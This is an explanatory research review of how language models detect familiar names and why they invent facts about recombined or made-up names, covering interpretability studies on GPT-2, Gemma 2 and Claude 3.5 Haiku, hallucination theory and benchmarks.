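Synthetic biographies let researchers control exactly which names occur. The main experiments in *How do language models learn facts?* use 64,000 fictional people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and a university. The first and middle names come from a list of 900 and the surnames from a list of 1,000, so on average each first name belongs to about 71 people and each surname to 64. The researchers trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on these biographies and tested it on 16,000 other people with names from the same lists. Almost all the test names are recombined names, with three parts instead of two, and none of the full names occur in training.

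If a model has no information about a person, its best prediction gives each attribute value a probability equal to that value's overall frequency. With 200 equally likely universities, the average loss is then ln 200, or 5.30 nats. If the model instead gives one university a probability of 50% without evidence and divides the rest equally, its average loss is 5.96 nats. An average loss above the 5.30-nat baseline is therefore a sign of misplaced confidence.

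The model first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Its loss then stayed at the baseline for a while before it began to learn about individuals. Soon after, its loss on unseen people rose above the baseline as it became overconfident about them. It was still less confident about unseen people than about those in its training text, so its predictions distinguished the two groups to some extent.

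This is what we would expect if the rarity argument is right, because nothing in the training text penalised a confident guess about somebody new. But the study doesn't isolate the cause, which would have required adding unfamiliar people to the training text and checking whether the overconfidence went away. The experiment also measures how confident the model's predictions are, and that confidence can rise without any recogniser firing.

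The study's later experiments suggest that a repair can have large side effects. When the researchers continued training on new people only, performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Including some of the original biographies only partly prevented this. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention behaved the same way, so the researchers concluded that the new facts were mainly corrupting those stored in the neurons. Further training on people who were rare in the original text didn't cause the same collapse. But learning a new person's attributes is a bigger change than learning to reject one name, so these results don't show how large the side effects of repairing a recogniser would be.

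### When a surname is a useful clue

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, did include unknown people in training. In their synthetic biographies, a surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. After the main training, they trained the models to answer questions about known people and to say "I don't know" about people who hadn't appeared in the biographies. They then tested the models on 5,000 other unknown people, whose names followed the same distribution as those of the known people.

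As ρ increased, the models refused less often and became less accurate on known people. Increasing the models' size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't solve the problem. Invented answers also became harder to detect, even with linear probes.

This looks more like a trade-off than an error on inputs absent from training. The connection from surname to attribute helps the model answer questions about known people, but it also suggests an answer for anyone else with the same surname. Whether that answer is an error depends on what the researcher wants. If ρ were 0.9 and new people followed the same rule, the surname's usual attribute would be right at least 90% of the time. That would make it a good prediction, but giving it would still be an error if the model should admit it doesn't know the person.

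Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that a method that generalises well has to pick up such correlations, and so will be overconfident on some inputs it has never seen. A method that responded only to exact copies of its training examples would make unknown inputs easy to detect, but would hardly generalise.

### Facts that appear once

A model can invent facts even if it recognises names perfectly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other information. A model that has never seen a person's birthday does best on the training objective by spreading its probability over all the dates. If it then has to write a date, it will nearly always be wrong.

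Kalai and colleagues connect the rate of such errors to Turing's estimate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, they expect a base model (one that has had only the initial training on text) to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ r − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, r is the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If r is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for a million.

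The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between how much probability the model gives to its more confident answers and how often those answers occur in the text. Training tends to keep δ small, because if rescaling these probabilities would reduce the loss, further training should rescale them. A model could avoid all errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would be a poor predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since later training can sacrifice calibration.

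*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had proved a simpler version without questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of this earlier bound is uninformative once the training text is too large relative to the number of possible unseen statements. In simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

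The theory doesn't explain the overconfidence about unseen synthetic people. A properly uncertain model would have had a baseline loss on them, but would still have given wrong answers when it had to choose one.

### Varying how often recombined names occur

An experiment could test the rarity argument by varying how often recombined names appear in training. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) uses a suitable set of synthetic people, with 10,000 unique names made from 400 first names and 1,000 surnames. The other 390,000 possible combinations could serve as the recombined names.

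The known people would keep the same attributes throughout many biographies. The researchers would add 100,000 sentences about people with recombined names, choosing the attributes at random each time so that there were no consistent facts about them to learn. Three versions of the text would use 100,000 recombined names once each, 10,000 names ten times each, and 1,000 names a hundred times each. Recombined names would be equally common overall in these versions, but the frequency of each name would differ. A control version would have no recombined names. The researchers should keep the frequencies of individual first names and surnames the same across all versions, and reserve some recombined names for testing only.

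After training, researchers would look for a recogniser, set its threshold so that it accepted 95% of the known names, and measure its false-positive rate on the recombined names. "Known" would have to mean that the model can recall a person's attributes, because a recombined name that appears a hundred times is also familiar through repetition.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer errors, but only on recombined names that appeared in training | Training corrects pairs individually |
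| Fewer errors on the reserved names too, especially after training on many different recombined names | Training presses against false names as a class |
| Errors remain on frequent recombined names but decrease when the attention heads have more dimensions | The errors are part of a trade-off |
| Errors remain on frequent recombined names, and removing the recogniser's signal there doesn't change the loss | The errors do little harm, or later layers correct them |

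Training several copies of the model from different random starts would help identify where the remaining errors come from. If they are accidental matches, like the interference weights in the toy model, each copy should accept a different set of false names. Errors caused by first names with unusually high values, as "Serge" probably has in GPT-2, should be more consistent across copies if those values reflect the training text.

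## Whether a false signal changes what the model says

If later layers correct the false signal for "Marshall Kong" or don't use it, readers of GPT-2's output won't notice the error. The signal can change the text only if it affects how later parts of the model determine whether to answer or what to answer. Researchers have studied this later stage in larger models, mostly by switching recognition signals on and off and comparing what the models write.

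### Recognition features in Gemma 2

Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director, and used the answers to sort the entities into known and unknown. They then looked at the last token of each name and gave every sparse autoencoder feature in every layer a separation score:

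separation score = share of known entities that activate the feature − share of unknown entities that activate it

For features that signal "unknown", the subtraction is reversed. A feature might score high on films and low on cities, so the researchers chose the features whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. As a check, they tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The unknown-entity features were more active on these titles, and the known-entity features were less active.

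The chosen feature for unknown entities fires on the film title "20 Angry Men" and on a supposed Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Both are famous titles with one part replaced, so the feature can detect at least some unfamiliar names made mostly of familiar parts. But these examples are hand-picked, and the separation scores come from real Wikidata entries that Gemma couldn't describe, so neither gives a false-positive rate for recombined names.

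### Steering the model

To steer a model with a feature, researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction d to the model's state x:

x_new = x + αd

Ferrando and colleagues added the direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions it couldn't answer. They used 100 questions about unknown entities and added the direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens marking the end of the question.

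| Change to the model | Effect on refusals about unknown entities |
|---|---|
| Add the unknown-entity direction | Refusals rise to almost 100% for all four types |
| Add the known-entity direction | Refusals fall slightly |
| Stop every component from writing to the unknown-entity direction | Refusals fall a lot |

The same feature could make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer once the researchers added the known-entity direction. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

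The known-entity direction had much less effect than the loss of the unknown-entity direction. So in Gemma 2 2B, a false "known" signal from an early layer might do little unless it also prevented the later "unknown" signal. The GPT-2 work doesn't cover this, because it describes a neuron that fires on known pairs but no separate signal for unknown ones.

Steering also changes the state much more than a single misfiring neuron is likely to. The researchers set α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the state vector. If d has length 1 and is perpendicular to the state, the added direction accounts for four fifths of the new state's squared length. Random features added at the same strength served as a control for the disturbance, so the direction clearly matters. But the test doesn't show what a false signal of ordinary size would do.

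Steering also affected the model's responses to direct questions about familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given entity and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". The model scored "Yes" higher than "No" even for unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction widened this gap slightly, and adding the unknown-entity direction to questions about known entities narrowed it.

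### How recognition could open the way to stored facts

The recognition signal affects refusals and also changes how later attention heads read the name. In Gemma 2, as in other models studied, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads then copy the requested attribute from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

Ferrando and colleagues traced this route by activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt about an unknown entity, replaced one internal state with the corresponding state from a prompt about a known entity, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the known entity's answer. Two of the heads that mattered for all four types, one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, paid much more attention to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the name made these heads attend to the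 name less, even if the entity was known, and adding the known-entity direction made them attend to it more.

A false signal would probably affect the output through the attention keys. A later head computes its key from the state at the name's last token, which includes the recognition feature, so the feature can raise or lower the matching score. The effect on attention can be large. If a name receives half of a head's attention and the unknown-entity feature lowers its matching score by 2, its share drops to 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%.

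If a false "known" signal worked the same way, later heads would attend strongly to a name the model has stored nothing about and copy whatever information was there. For "Tim Jordan", that might include traces of both Tim Duncan and Michael Jordan, so the model could confidently give basketball as Tim Jordan's sport. This is a prediction from the mechanism, and Ferrando and colleagues did not observe it.

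In Wang and Song's occupation test, GPT-5.6 Luna never gave a celebrity's occupation for a name that shared only one part with the celebrity's, which is some evidence against strong leaks of this kind. But each test name included part of only one celebrity's name. A name built from two famous people with the same job would be a better test, because the traces of that job would add up.

### Refusal by default

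Researchers at Anthropic found a different arrangement in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in work also described in Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Without the usual chat format, the model completed a sentence by naming pickleball as the sport of "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When a user asked about his sport in a chat, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

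The researchers traced which features contributed to the apology. A group of "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in nearly any chat, which suggests that refusal is the default. The "can't answer" features also received input from features for unfamiliar names, which were themselves activated by the separate tokens of the name and by a general feature for first names.

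For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. The model then answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed these features for Michael Jordan, the model sometimes gave uncertain answers such as "Underspecified".

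One intervention contradicted the proposed circuit, as activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions that did work usually had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers thought they had found only part of the mechanism.

A common first name helps activate GPT-2's detector. If this account is right, the general first-name feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku instead supports the unfamiliar-name signal, and only features for a particular person can override that signal. A recombined name would then cause false recognition mainly by activating features for somebody who shares part of that name. "Michael Batkin" is a weak test of this because "Batkin" isn't a famous surname, so "Tim Jordan" would be a better one.

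### A familiar name with a missing fact

The Anthropic researchers also studied a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. They asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it couldn't confidently name one.

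Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model refused. So in this case, a recognition signal at its natural strength helped cause a false statement.

The model had learned Karpathy's name, so this wasn't spurious recognition. The mistake arose because the signal for a familiar person also acted as a signal for a known answer.

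| Question | Name learned? | Fact available? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Yes | None |
| Michael Batkin's sport | No | No | None, if the model refuses |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | Apparently not | Correct recognition suppresses a refusal that was needed |
| The sport of a recombined name that activates the known-entity features | No | No | False recognition suppresses the refusal |

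A perfect recogniser of names would prevent the last error, but to prevent the one about Karpathy, the model would need a signal about the specific fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a possible such signal in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B. They measured a feature at the end of each question and compared its activation on questions the model then answered correctly and incorrectly. Given one question of each kind, one could use the feature's activation to tell which was which about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on phrases about undisclosed or undetermined information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

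The "apparently not" in the table is a guess, since the model may know one of Karpathy's papers and have failed to retrieve it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a way to distinguish failed retrieval from missing knowledge. They repeat the question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, because the model could retrieve the knowledge. If every version gives a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. If no version is right but at least one expresses uncertainty, they don't count it as a hallucination.

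These labels depend on which wordings the researchers try, and another rephrasing can always produce a right answer. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the labels became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases, so ten rewordings of the Karpathy question would be a reasonable start.

### A replication attempt in Gemma 2 2B

In a 2026 replication attempt, a researcher compared prompts about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and found 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. Adding these features to the Batkin prompt at their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 8.7%. At twice the normal strength, "basketball" became the most likely answer, at 12.5%, but at five times the normal strength its probability fell to 1.6% as other words became more likely.

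This shows that features from one person can change the answer about another. It is weaker evidence about recognition, because the 4,697 features include whatever the model represents about Jordan himself. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, activating more general features made the model name an apparently random sport, as we would expect if those features signalled familiarity without identifying anyone.

A control in the replication also failed. Switching off all 4,697 features in the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but switching off the same number of random features lowered it about as much. The researcher then tried 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the unknown names. Switching these off caused a 1.8% drop, compared with an average of 7.0% for 535 random features. The random set was five times larger,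 so this comparison isn't very informative.

None of this directly tests the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The base version of Gemma has no default refusal to suppress, and it guessed that Michael Batkin plays golf without any intervention.

### Neurons for particular entities

The features for Michael Jordan in Claude 3.5 Haiku are one way for a model to represent a particular person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for something simpler, a single neuron for each entity. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and measured every neuron's activity at the last token of the name, relative to its activity on general prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

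score = (mean activity)² / (standard deviation of the activity)

so that the top neuron responded both strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, the top neuron was in the first six of the 28 layers for 198 of the 200 entities.

To test whether the model needed these neurons, the researchers reversed their activity. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activity by −3 reduced a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect.

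In a second test, the researchers checked whether activating a neuron could supply an identity that the prompt left out. They replaced the name in a question with "X" and set the model's state there to an average over many entities. They then activated one neuron and counted a success if the start of a right answer was among the five most likely next tokens. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, activating the right entity's neuron succeeded 63.3% of the time. Using the average state alone and activating a neuron for some other entity each succeeded 1.8% of the time.

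If one of these neurons fired on somebody else's name, it could therefore lead the model to recall facts about the wrong person. But the intervention may be much stronger than a natural error. The researchers tried multipliers up to 200 and kept the best one for each entity. They acknowledge that this could make the result look better than a fixed multiplier would. The causal effects were also weaker in the six other models they tested.

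Most misspellings and other variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. Variants of "FBI" also shared a top neuron, as did the names for Paris in several languages. This tolerance is useful for misspellings, but it raises the question of how much of a name can change before the neuron stops responding. These tests changed one name at a time and didn't swap parts between names.

Yona and colleagues published a list of neurons in which "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" share one neuron, "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" share another, and "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid" share a third. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activity at the end of the name, so these neurons may respond mainly to the last word.

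For Japan and Madrid, the shared neuron could also reflect a real connection, since Atlético is a Madrid football club. The clearest sign of a partial match is Helen of Troy, where the neuron passed the suppression test for Troy but failed it for Helen, as we might expect if it responded to the word "Troy" without being important for facts about her. But the last word doesn't always determine the neuron, since "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different ones.

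### Answers about mixed names

Steering shows what a recognition signal can do, but researchers can also give models invented names and count how often the models describe them. *HalluLens* includes 8,000 questions about invented names, 2,000 each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. The researchers made names such as "Penapis lusitanica", a supposed animal, by mixing or swapping words from real names, and checked a database to exclude any that existed. Recombined pairs arise in a similar way, although the source names here needn't be ones the model knows.

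A second test used 1,950 names of businesses, events and products that language models had made up. The researchers searched the web to check that none of these things existed. In both tests, another language model judged whether each answer treated the invented thing as real. Its judgements agreed with people's about 95% of the time.

The table gives the false acceptance rates for both kinds of name. The first column of figures comes from a separate test in *HalluLens* and shows how often each model declined to answer questions it should have been able to answer, which were based on Wikipedia pages. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

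| Model | Refused Wikipedia questions | Accepted mixed names | Accepted made-up businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 19.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 40.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 94.7% | 78.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 90.9% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.9% | 58.7% | 21.5% |
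| Gemma 2 27B | 19.2% | 61.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 64.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.9% | 48.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6% | 69.1% | 10.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 65.9% | 18.7% |

Every model accepted more mixed names than made-up businesses, events and products. The familiar parts of the mixed names may explain this, but so may the difference in subject, since a model may have more reason to doubt a particular bookshop than an obscure plant. A fair comparison would use the same subject for both, testing mixed plant names against plant names made from unfamiliar words.

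The averages also hide differences between subjects. Gemma models tend to refuse questions about medicines. If Gemma 2 9B refused all of them, its overall acceptance rate of 58.7% implies that it accepted about 78% of the invented animals, plants and bacteria.

Wang and Song found mostly lower rates in three 2026 models, but they told the models not to guess, whereas *HalluLens* asks for a description of the thing as if it existed. The lower rates therefore aren't evidence that newer models make fewer such errors.

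### Other reasons for an invented answer

A model may describe something that doesn't exist simply because it rarely refuses to answer. The *HalluLens* figures fit this explanation fairly well. The two Mistral models refused the fewest or nearly the fewest Wikipedia questions and accepted over 90% of the mixed names. Across all thirteen models, the rank correlation between refusing Wikipedia questions and accepting mixed names is about −0.59. But the two Claude models refused more than half of the Wikipedia questions and still accepted most of the mixed names.

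A habit of answering could produce inventions even with a recogniser that made no mistakes, as in the Bielik models' biographies of made-up athletes.

One of Kim and colleagues' instructions tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. If a model describes a recombined name under ordinary instructions but declines under this one, habit becomes the more likely explanation. This wouldn't be conclusive, because the instruction might also overcome a weak false signal.

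The parts of a name can also support a sensible guess. "Lusitanica" refers to Lusitania, a Roman province that covered much of modern Portugal, so a model could guess that an animal with this name lives there. *HalluLens* quotes a Claude answer describing the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" as native to Mexico. The second word honours T. S. Brandegee, a botanist who collected plants in Mexico, which may explain the answer. The model would need to understand only the separate words to make such a guess.

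An invented personal name may belong to a real person. Suppose one American in 100 has a certain first name, one in 10,000 has a certain surname, and the two are independent. In a population of 330 million, about 330 people would have both. If one of them appeared often enough in the training text, the recogniser's firing would be correct. The database checks in *HalluLens* reduce this problem for species and medicines, but a similar check on people would have to cover the training text.

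### Testing the missing link

Steering shows that a strong recognition signal can make a model invent facts, and models given mixed names invent facts without steering. To connect either result to the GPT-2 detector, researchers would have to trace an accidental match from an early layer to the answer.

Researchers could test the first part of this path in GPT-2 itself. They would run recombined pairs through the model, record the real activity of neuron 0.2946, and train a linear probe in a middle layer to separate known pairs from unknown ones. If the probe also scored false pairs highly, they could reset the neuron to its usual level for unknown pairs and see whether the score fell. If it didn't change, the neuron's error had little influence on what the probe measured.

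GPT-2 is a poor choice for testing whether a false signal changes what a model says, because it continues almost any sentence and doesn't normally refuse. Gemma 2 2B would be more suitable because it has a chat version that sometimes refuses, and Ferrando and colleagues have already identified recognition features in its middle layers. They also found features in earlier layers that separate known from unknown entities less well. Some of these might make the same kind of error as the GPT-2 neuron, but researchers would first need to show that one does.

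Researchers could then compare recombined names that activate the early detector with ones that don't. The two groups should contain equally common first names and surnames, and no full name should appear in the training text, as far as anyone can check. Where possible, each surname should appear in both groups with different first names, so that guesses based on the surname affect both groups equally. The researchers would ask the same questions about every name and count how often the model invented an answer.

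Next, they would reset the detector at the last token of each name to its usual level for unknown names. Setting it to a large negative value would repeat the problem with strong steering. If F is the rate of invention for names that activate the detector and N is the rate for those that don't, the detector's effect is

(F before − F after) − (N before − N after)

Suppose the model invents answers for 40% of the names that activate the detector and 30% of the others. If resetting the detector lowers the first rate to 31% and leaves the second at 30%, the detector accounts for 9 percentage points. The remaining 31% would need another explanation, such as habit or guessing. If the first rate stayed at 40%, the original difference probably came from something else about the names. The researchers would need about 360 names in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between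 40% and 30% at the usual level of statistical significance.

Researchers should also raise the detector's activation on names that don't normally activate it to the level it reaches on known names. If the model then made up more answers, that would show that a false signal of ordinary size is enough to cause invention. Changing random neurons by the same amount would serve as a control. If the proposed path is right, the middle-layer recognition features should change along with the answers.

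A negative result for one neuron would be inconclusive if several early neurons carry the same signal, as the list's author suspects they do in GPT-2. The researchers would then have to reset the whole group. In GPT-2 they could also block head 7's attention to the first word, which should affect every neuron that depends on the match. But head 7 may do other things with that word, so any change in the output would be harder to attribute to recognition.

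## Finding the false entries in a list of what a model knows

"Marshall Kong" is a false entry in a list of the names GPT-2's first layer recognises, even if later layers correct the error. Most entries in such a list can be false even when the detector rejects nearly all unknown names, because unknown names far outnumber known ones.

GPT-2's vocabulary allows 2,525,766,049 (50,257²) possible pairs of tokens. If GPT-2 knew 100,000 of them, and a detector accepted 90% of those and one in 10,000 of the rest, the resulting list would have 90,000 real entries and about 252,600 false ones, a precision of 26%. To reach 90% precision with the same real entries, the list could have only 10,000 false ones, which would require a false-positive rate of about 4 in a million.

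The same calculation works as a ratio:

real entries / false entries = (known pairs / unknown pairs) × (share of known pairs accepted / share of unknown pairs accepted)

In the example, there are about 25,257 unknown pairs for every known one, and the detector is 9,000 times as likely to accept a known pair as an unknown one. The list therefore has about 0.36 real entries for each false one (9,000/25,257).

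Testing fewer candidates improves precision. Suppose only 50 million of the possible pairs occur in a large collection of text, and these include all the known ones. With the same error rates, a list made from these pairs would have about 5,000 false entries and a precision of 95%. This is a good way to get a list with few false entries, but it doesn't show the detector's errors on pairs that never occur in the text.

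A detector can do well on a balanced test set and still produce a list of mostly false entries. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to separate 10,000 real words from nonwords, using the internal state of Meta's Llama 2 7B at the end of each word. The nonwords were shuffled pieces of real words, with beginnings kept at the beginning and endings at the end, so they resemble recombined pairs. At the best layer, the classifier was right 89% of the time. If a detector of GPT-2 pairs were wrong about 11% of both known and unknown pairs, only about one in 3,100 of the pairs it listed as known would be real, because unknown pairs far outnumber known ones.

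The published GPT-2 list is far better than that. If half of its 192 entries are false, the filter accepted about 96 of some 2.5 billion unknown pairs, or 4 in 100 million. The true rate is somewhat higher, because the author considered only pairs in which both tokens begin with a space. But a threshold strict enough to leave only 192 entries must also exclude most of the pairs GPT-2 knows.

### Which entries are really false

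Some entries on the two published lists look like errors but are pieces of real names.

| Kind of entry | Examples | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| End missing | "Joe Rog", "Philadelphia Inqu", "Robert Down" | Joe Rogan, the Philadelphia Inquirer, Robert Downey |
| Middle missing | "Call Duty", "Ghost Shell", "Fall Boy", "Philip Dick" | Call of Duty, Ghost in the Shell, Fall Out Boy, Philip K. Dick |
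| Beginning missing | "Louis Blues", "Lives Matter" | the St. Louis Blues, Black Lives Matter |
| No evident source | "Capitol dioxide", "electrical flowers", "Samsung Davis" | None, though the separate words may come from different names |

"Joe Rog" is a correct detection if GPT-2 splits "Joe Rogan" into "Joe", "Rog" and "an", because the first two tokens then appear together whenever a text contains his full name. "Call Duty" is harder to classify. It is evidence that GPT-2 knows the game "Call of Duty", but the two words are not adjacent in the title.

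By a rough hand count, about 110 of the 192 entries in the original list are complete names or ordinary phrases, about 20 look like fragments of longer ones, and about 60 have no obvious source. Precision is about 57% if the fragments count as errors and 68% if they don't. Another reader would classify some entries differently.

People also misjudge complete names. Luther Strange was a US senator from Alabama, but his name looks like a recombination. "Alexander Reed", on the revised list, looks like an ordinary name, and some people surely have it, but GPT-2 may never have learned it. People judging by eye therefore tend to reject real entries that look strange and accept false ones that look ordinary. The second mistake is especially likely with recombined names, because their parts are familiar to the reader too.

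### Counting the pair in text

The most direct test is to count how often each pair occurs in the training text or, for GPT-2, in a substitute such as OpenWebText.

A single occurrence of a word pair proves little. In a text of 10 billion tokens, a word that occurs a million times should be followed by a word that occurs 10,000 times about once by chance. If the pair occurs 500 times, chance is not a plausible explanation. Comparing the count with the number expected by chance also prevents phrases like "of the" from passing just because both words are common.

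Counting only adjacent words would reject "Call Duty". Allowing the two words to appear anywhere within five tokens of each other would accept it, but would also accept more pairs that merely share a topic.

If a pair never occurs in 10 billion tokens, its true frequency in that kind of text is probably below 3 in 10 billion, so it is unlikely to have appeared in GPT-2's training data often enough for the model to learn it. The main weakness is that the substitute text may lack some of the pages GPT-2 was trained on, so a name that was common on a few missing pages would wrongly fail the check. Counting also can't show that the model retained a pair.

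Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, used token-pair counts from OpenWebText to evaluate the first-layer heads of GPT-2. For each possible second token, they ranked all 50,257 first tokens by the part of the matching score that depends only on the two tokens, and compared the ranking with the counts. They measured the agreement by AUROC, roughly the probability that a ranking puts a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 had the highest mean AUROC, 0.88, and the next best head reached 0.81.

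This supports the idea that head 7 matches the parts of known pairs, but an AUROC of 0.88 is compatible with very poor precision. Kamoda and colleagues weighted pairs by their counts, so common pairs dominate the result. AUROC also reflects every cut-off, while a list depends only on the highest-scoring pairs. If the scores of known and unknown pairs followed two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that let through one unknown pair in 10,000 would find only about 2% of the known ones.

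Kamoda and colleagues also found that head 7 favours rare tokens regardless of the current token. The rank correlation between a token's frequency and this part of its score was −0.68. This may be partly why odd word pieces such as "Kend" and "Quant" each begin four entries on the original list. A corpus count should remove most such entries.

### Using the full model's prediction

The LessWrong commenter suggested giving GPT-2 the first word and checking how strongly it predicts the second. This test needs no corpus and little compute. One run on a first token gives the probabilities of all 50,257 possible second tokens, so about 50,000 very short runs cover every pair.

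A fixed probability cut-off rejects "Michael Jordan" if many surnames can follow "Michael". Comparing the probability of "Jordan" after "Michael" with how common "Jordan" is overall solves this problem. But GPT-2 has learned that surnames follow first names, so almost any surname, including "Duncan", becomes more likely after "Michael".

A better test compares the surname's probability after one first name with its probability after others. Suppose that "Duncan" typically has a probability of 0.05% after a first name, but 0.1% after "Michael" and 4% after "Tim". "Duncan" is then 80 times as likely as usual after "Tim", but only twice as likely after "Michael", so a cut-off of ten times the usual probability would separate the two names. These figures are invented, and anyone using the test would have to choose the cut-off using pairs that GPT-2 certainly knows.

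The test's errors should differ from the detector's. GPT-2 predicts the second word before reading it, so an accidental match between the two words in head 7 can't affect the result. Some errors may still overlap, because GPT-2 uses the same token codes to read words and to predict them. Two surnames with similar codes could therefore cause errors in both the test and the detector.

Cut-off names such as "Joe Rog" should pass the test, while "Call Duty" should fail because "of" normally follows "Call" in the game's title. The test also misses pairs that the model recognises but would rarely predict.

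### Asking for facts

Asking the model about attributes, such as a player's birthplace, tests whether it has stored any facts about a name. This test needs questions with known answers and a model that can answer them, so it works poorly for GPT-2 and for phrases such as "glass ceiling". It also rejects names that the model recognises but has stored no facts about.

Guessing is a bigger problem for a long list than for a small experiment. If a model guesses each attribute correctly 10% of the time, and two right answers out of four count as knowledge, about 5% of unknown names would pass. That is about 13,000 of the 252,600 false entries in the opening example.

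Questioning a model can also produce the list itself. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush. They used the model to pick out the names in its answers, asked about those names, and continued to a depth of ten rounds. The result, GPTKB, cost $3,500 to produce and has 101 million statements about 2.9 million entities. Hu and colleagues asked about 5.8 million names, and the model returned nothing for half of them.

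To estimate the error rate, another model, Llama 3.1 70B, checked a sample of entries against web search results. It verified 74% of the entities, rated 9% plausible, and found no support for the other 17%. It rated 31% of the statements true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. Some of the unsupported entities formed series, such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", in which the model that produced the list had added new numbers to a familiar pattern. Because each new name becomes the subject of another question, one invented name can lead to more.

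These figures mainly measure whether something exists and appears on the web, so they are only a rough guide to how many of the names GPT-4o-mini had learned. A real but obscure village could fail, and a well-documented person would pass even if the model had merely guessed that such a person existed.

In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined a later version of GPTKB, built from GPT-4.1, and found that about 75% of its statements were true. They also checked random statements by hand until they had 50 they couldn't confirm. In 32, the object was wrong, usually because it belonged to a related entity. Nine were about subjects that were nonexistent, ambiguous or obscure. The other nine had dubious relations, probably because the software that assembled the list had wrongly merged different ones. So nearly a fifth of the apparent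 errors probably came from the listing method rather than the model, as "Call Duty" may in GPT-2.

Requiring a model to give each fact in both directions would remove many true marriages from the list. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 statements about spouses for which the list lacked the reverse statement, and asked GPT-4.1 for the reverse. It gave the expected name only 9% of the time.

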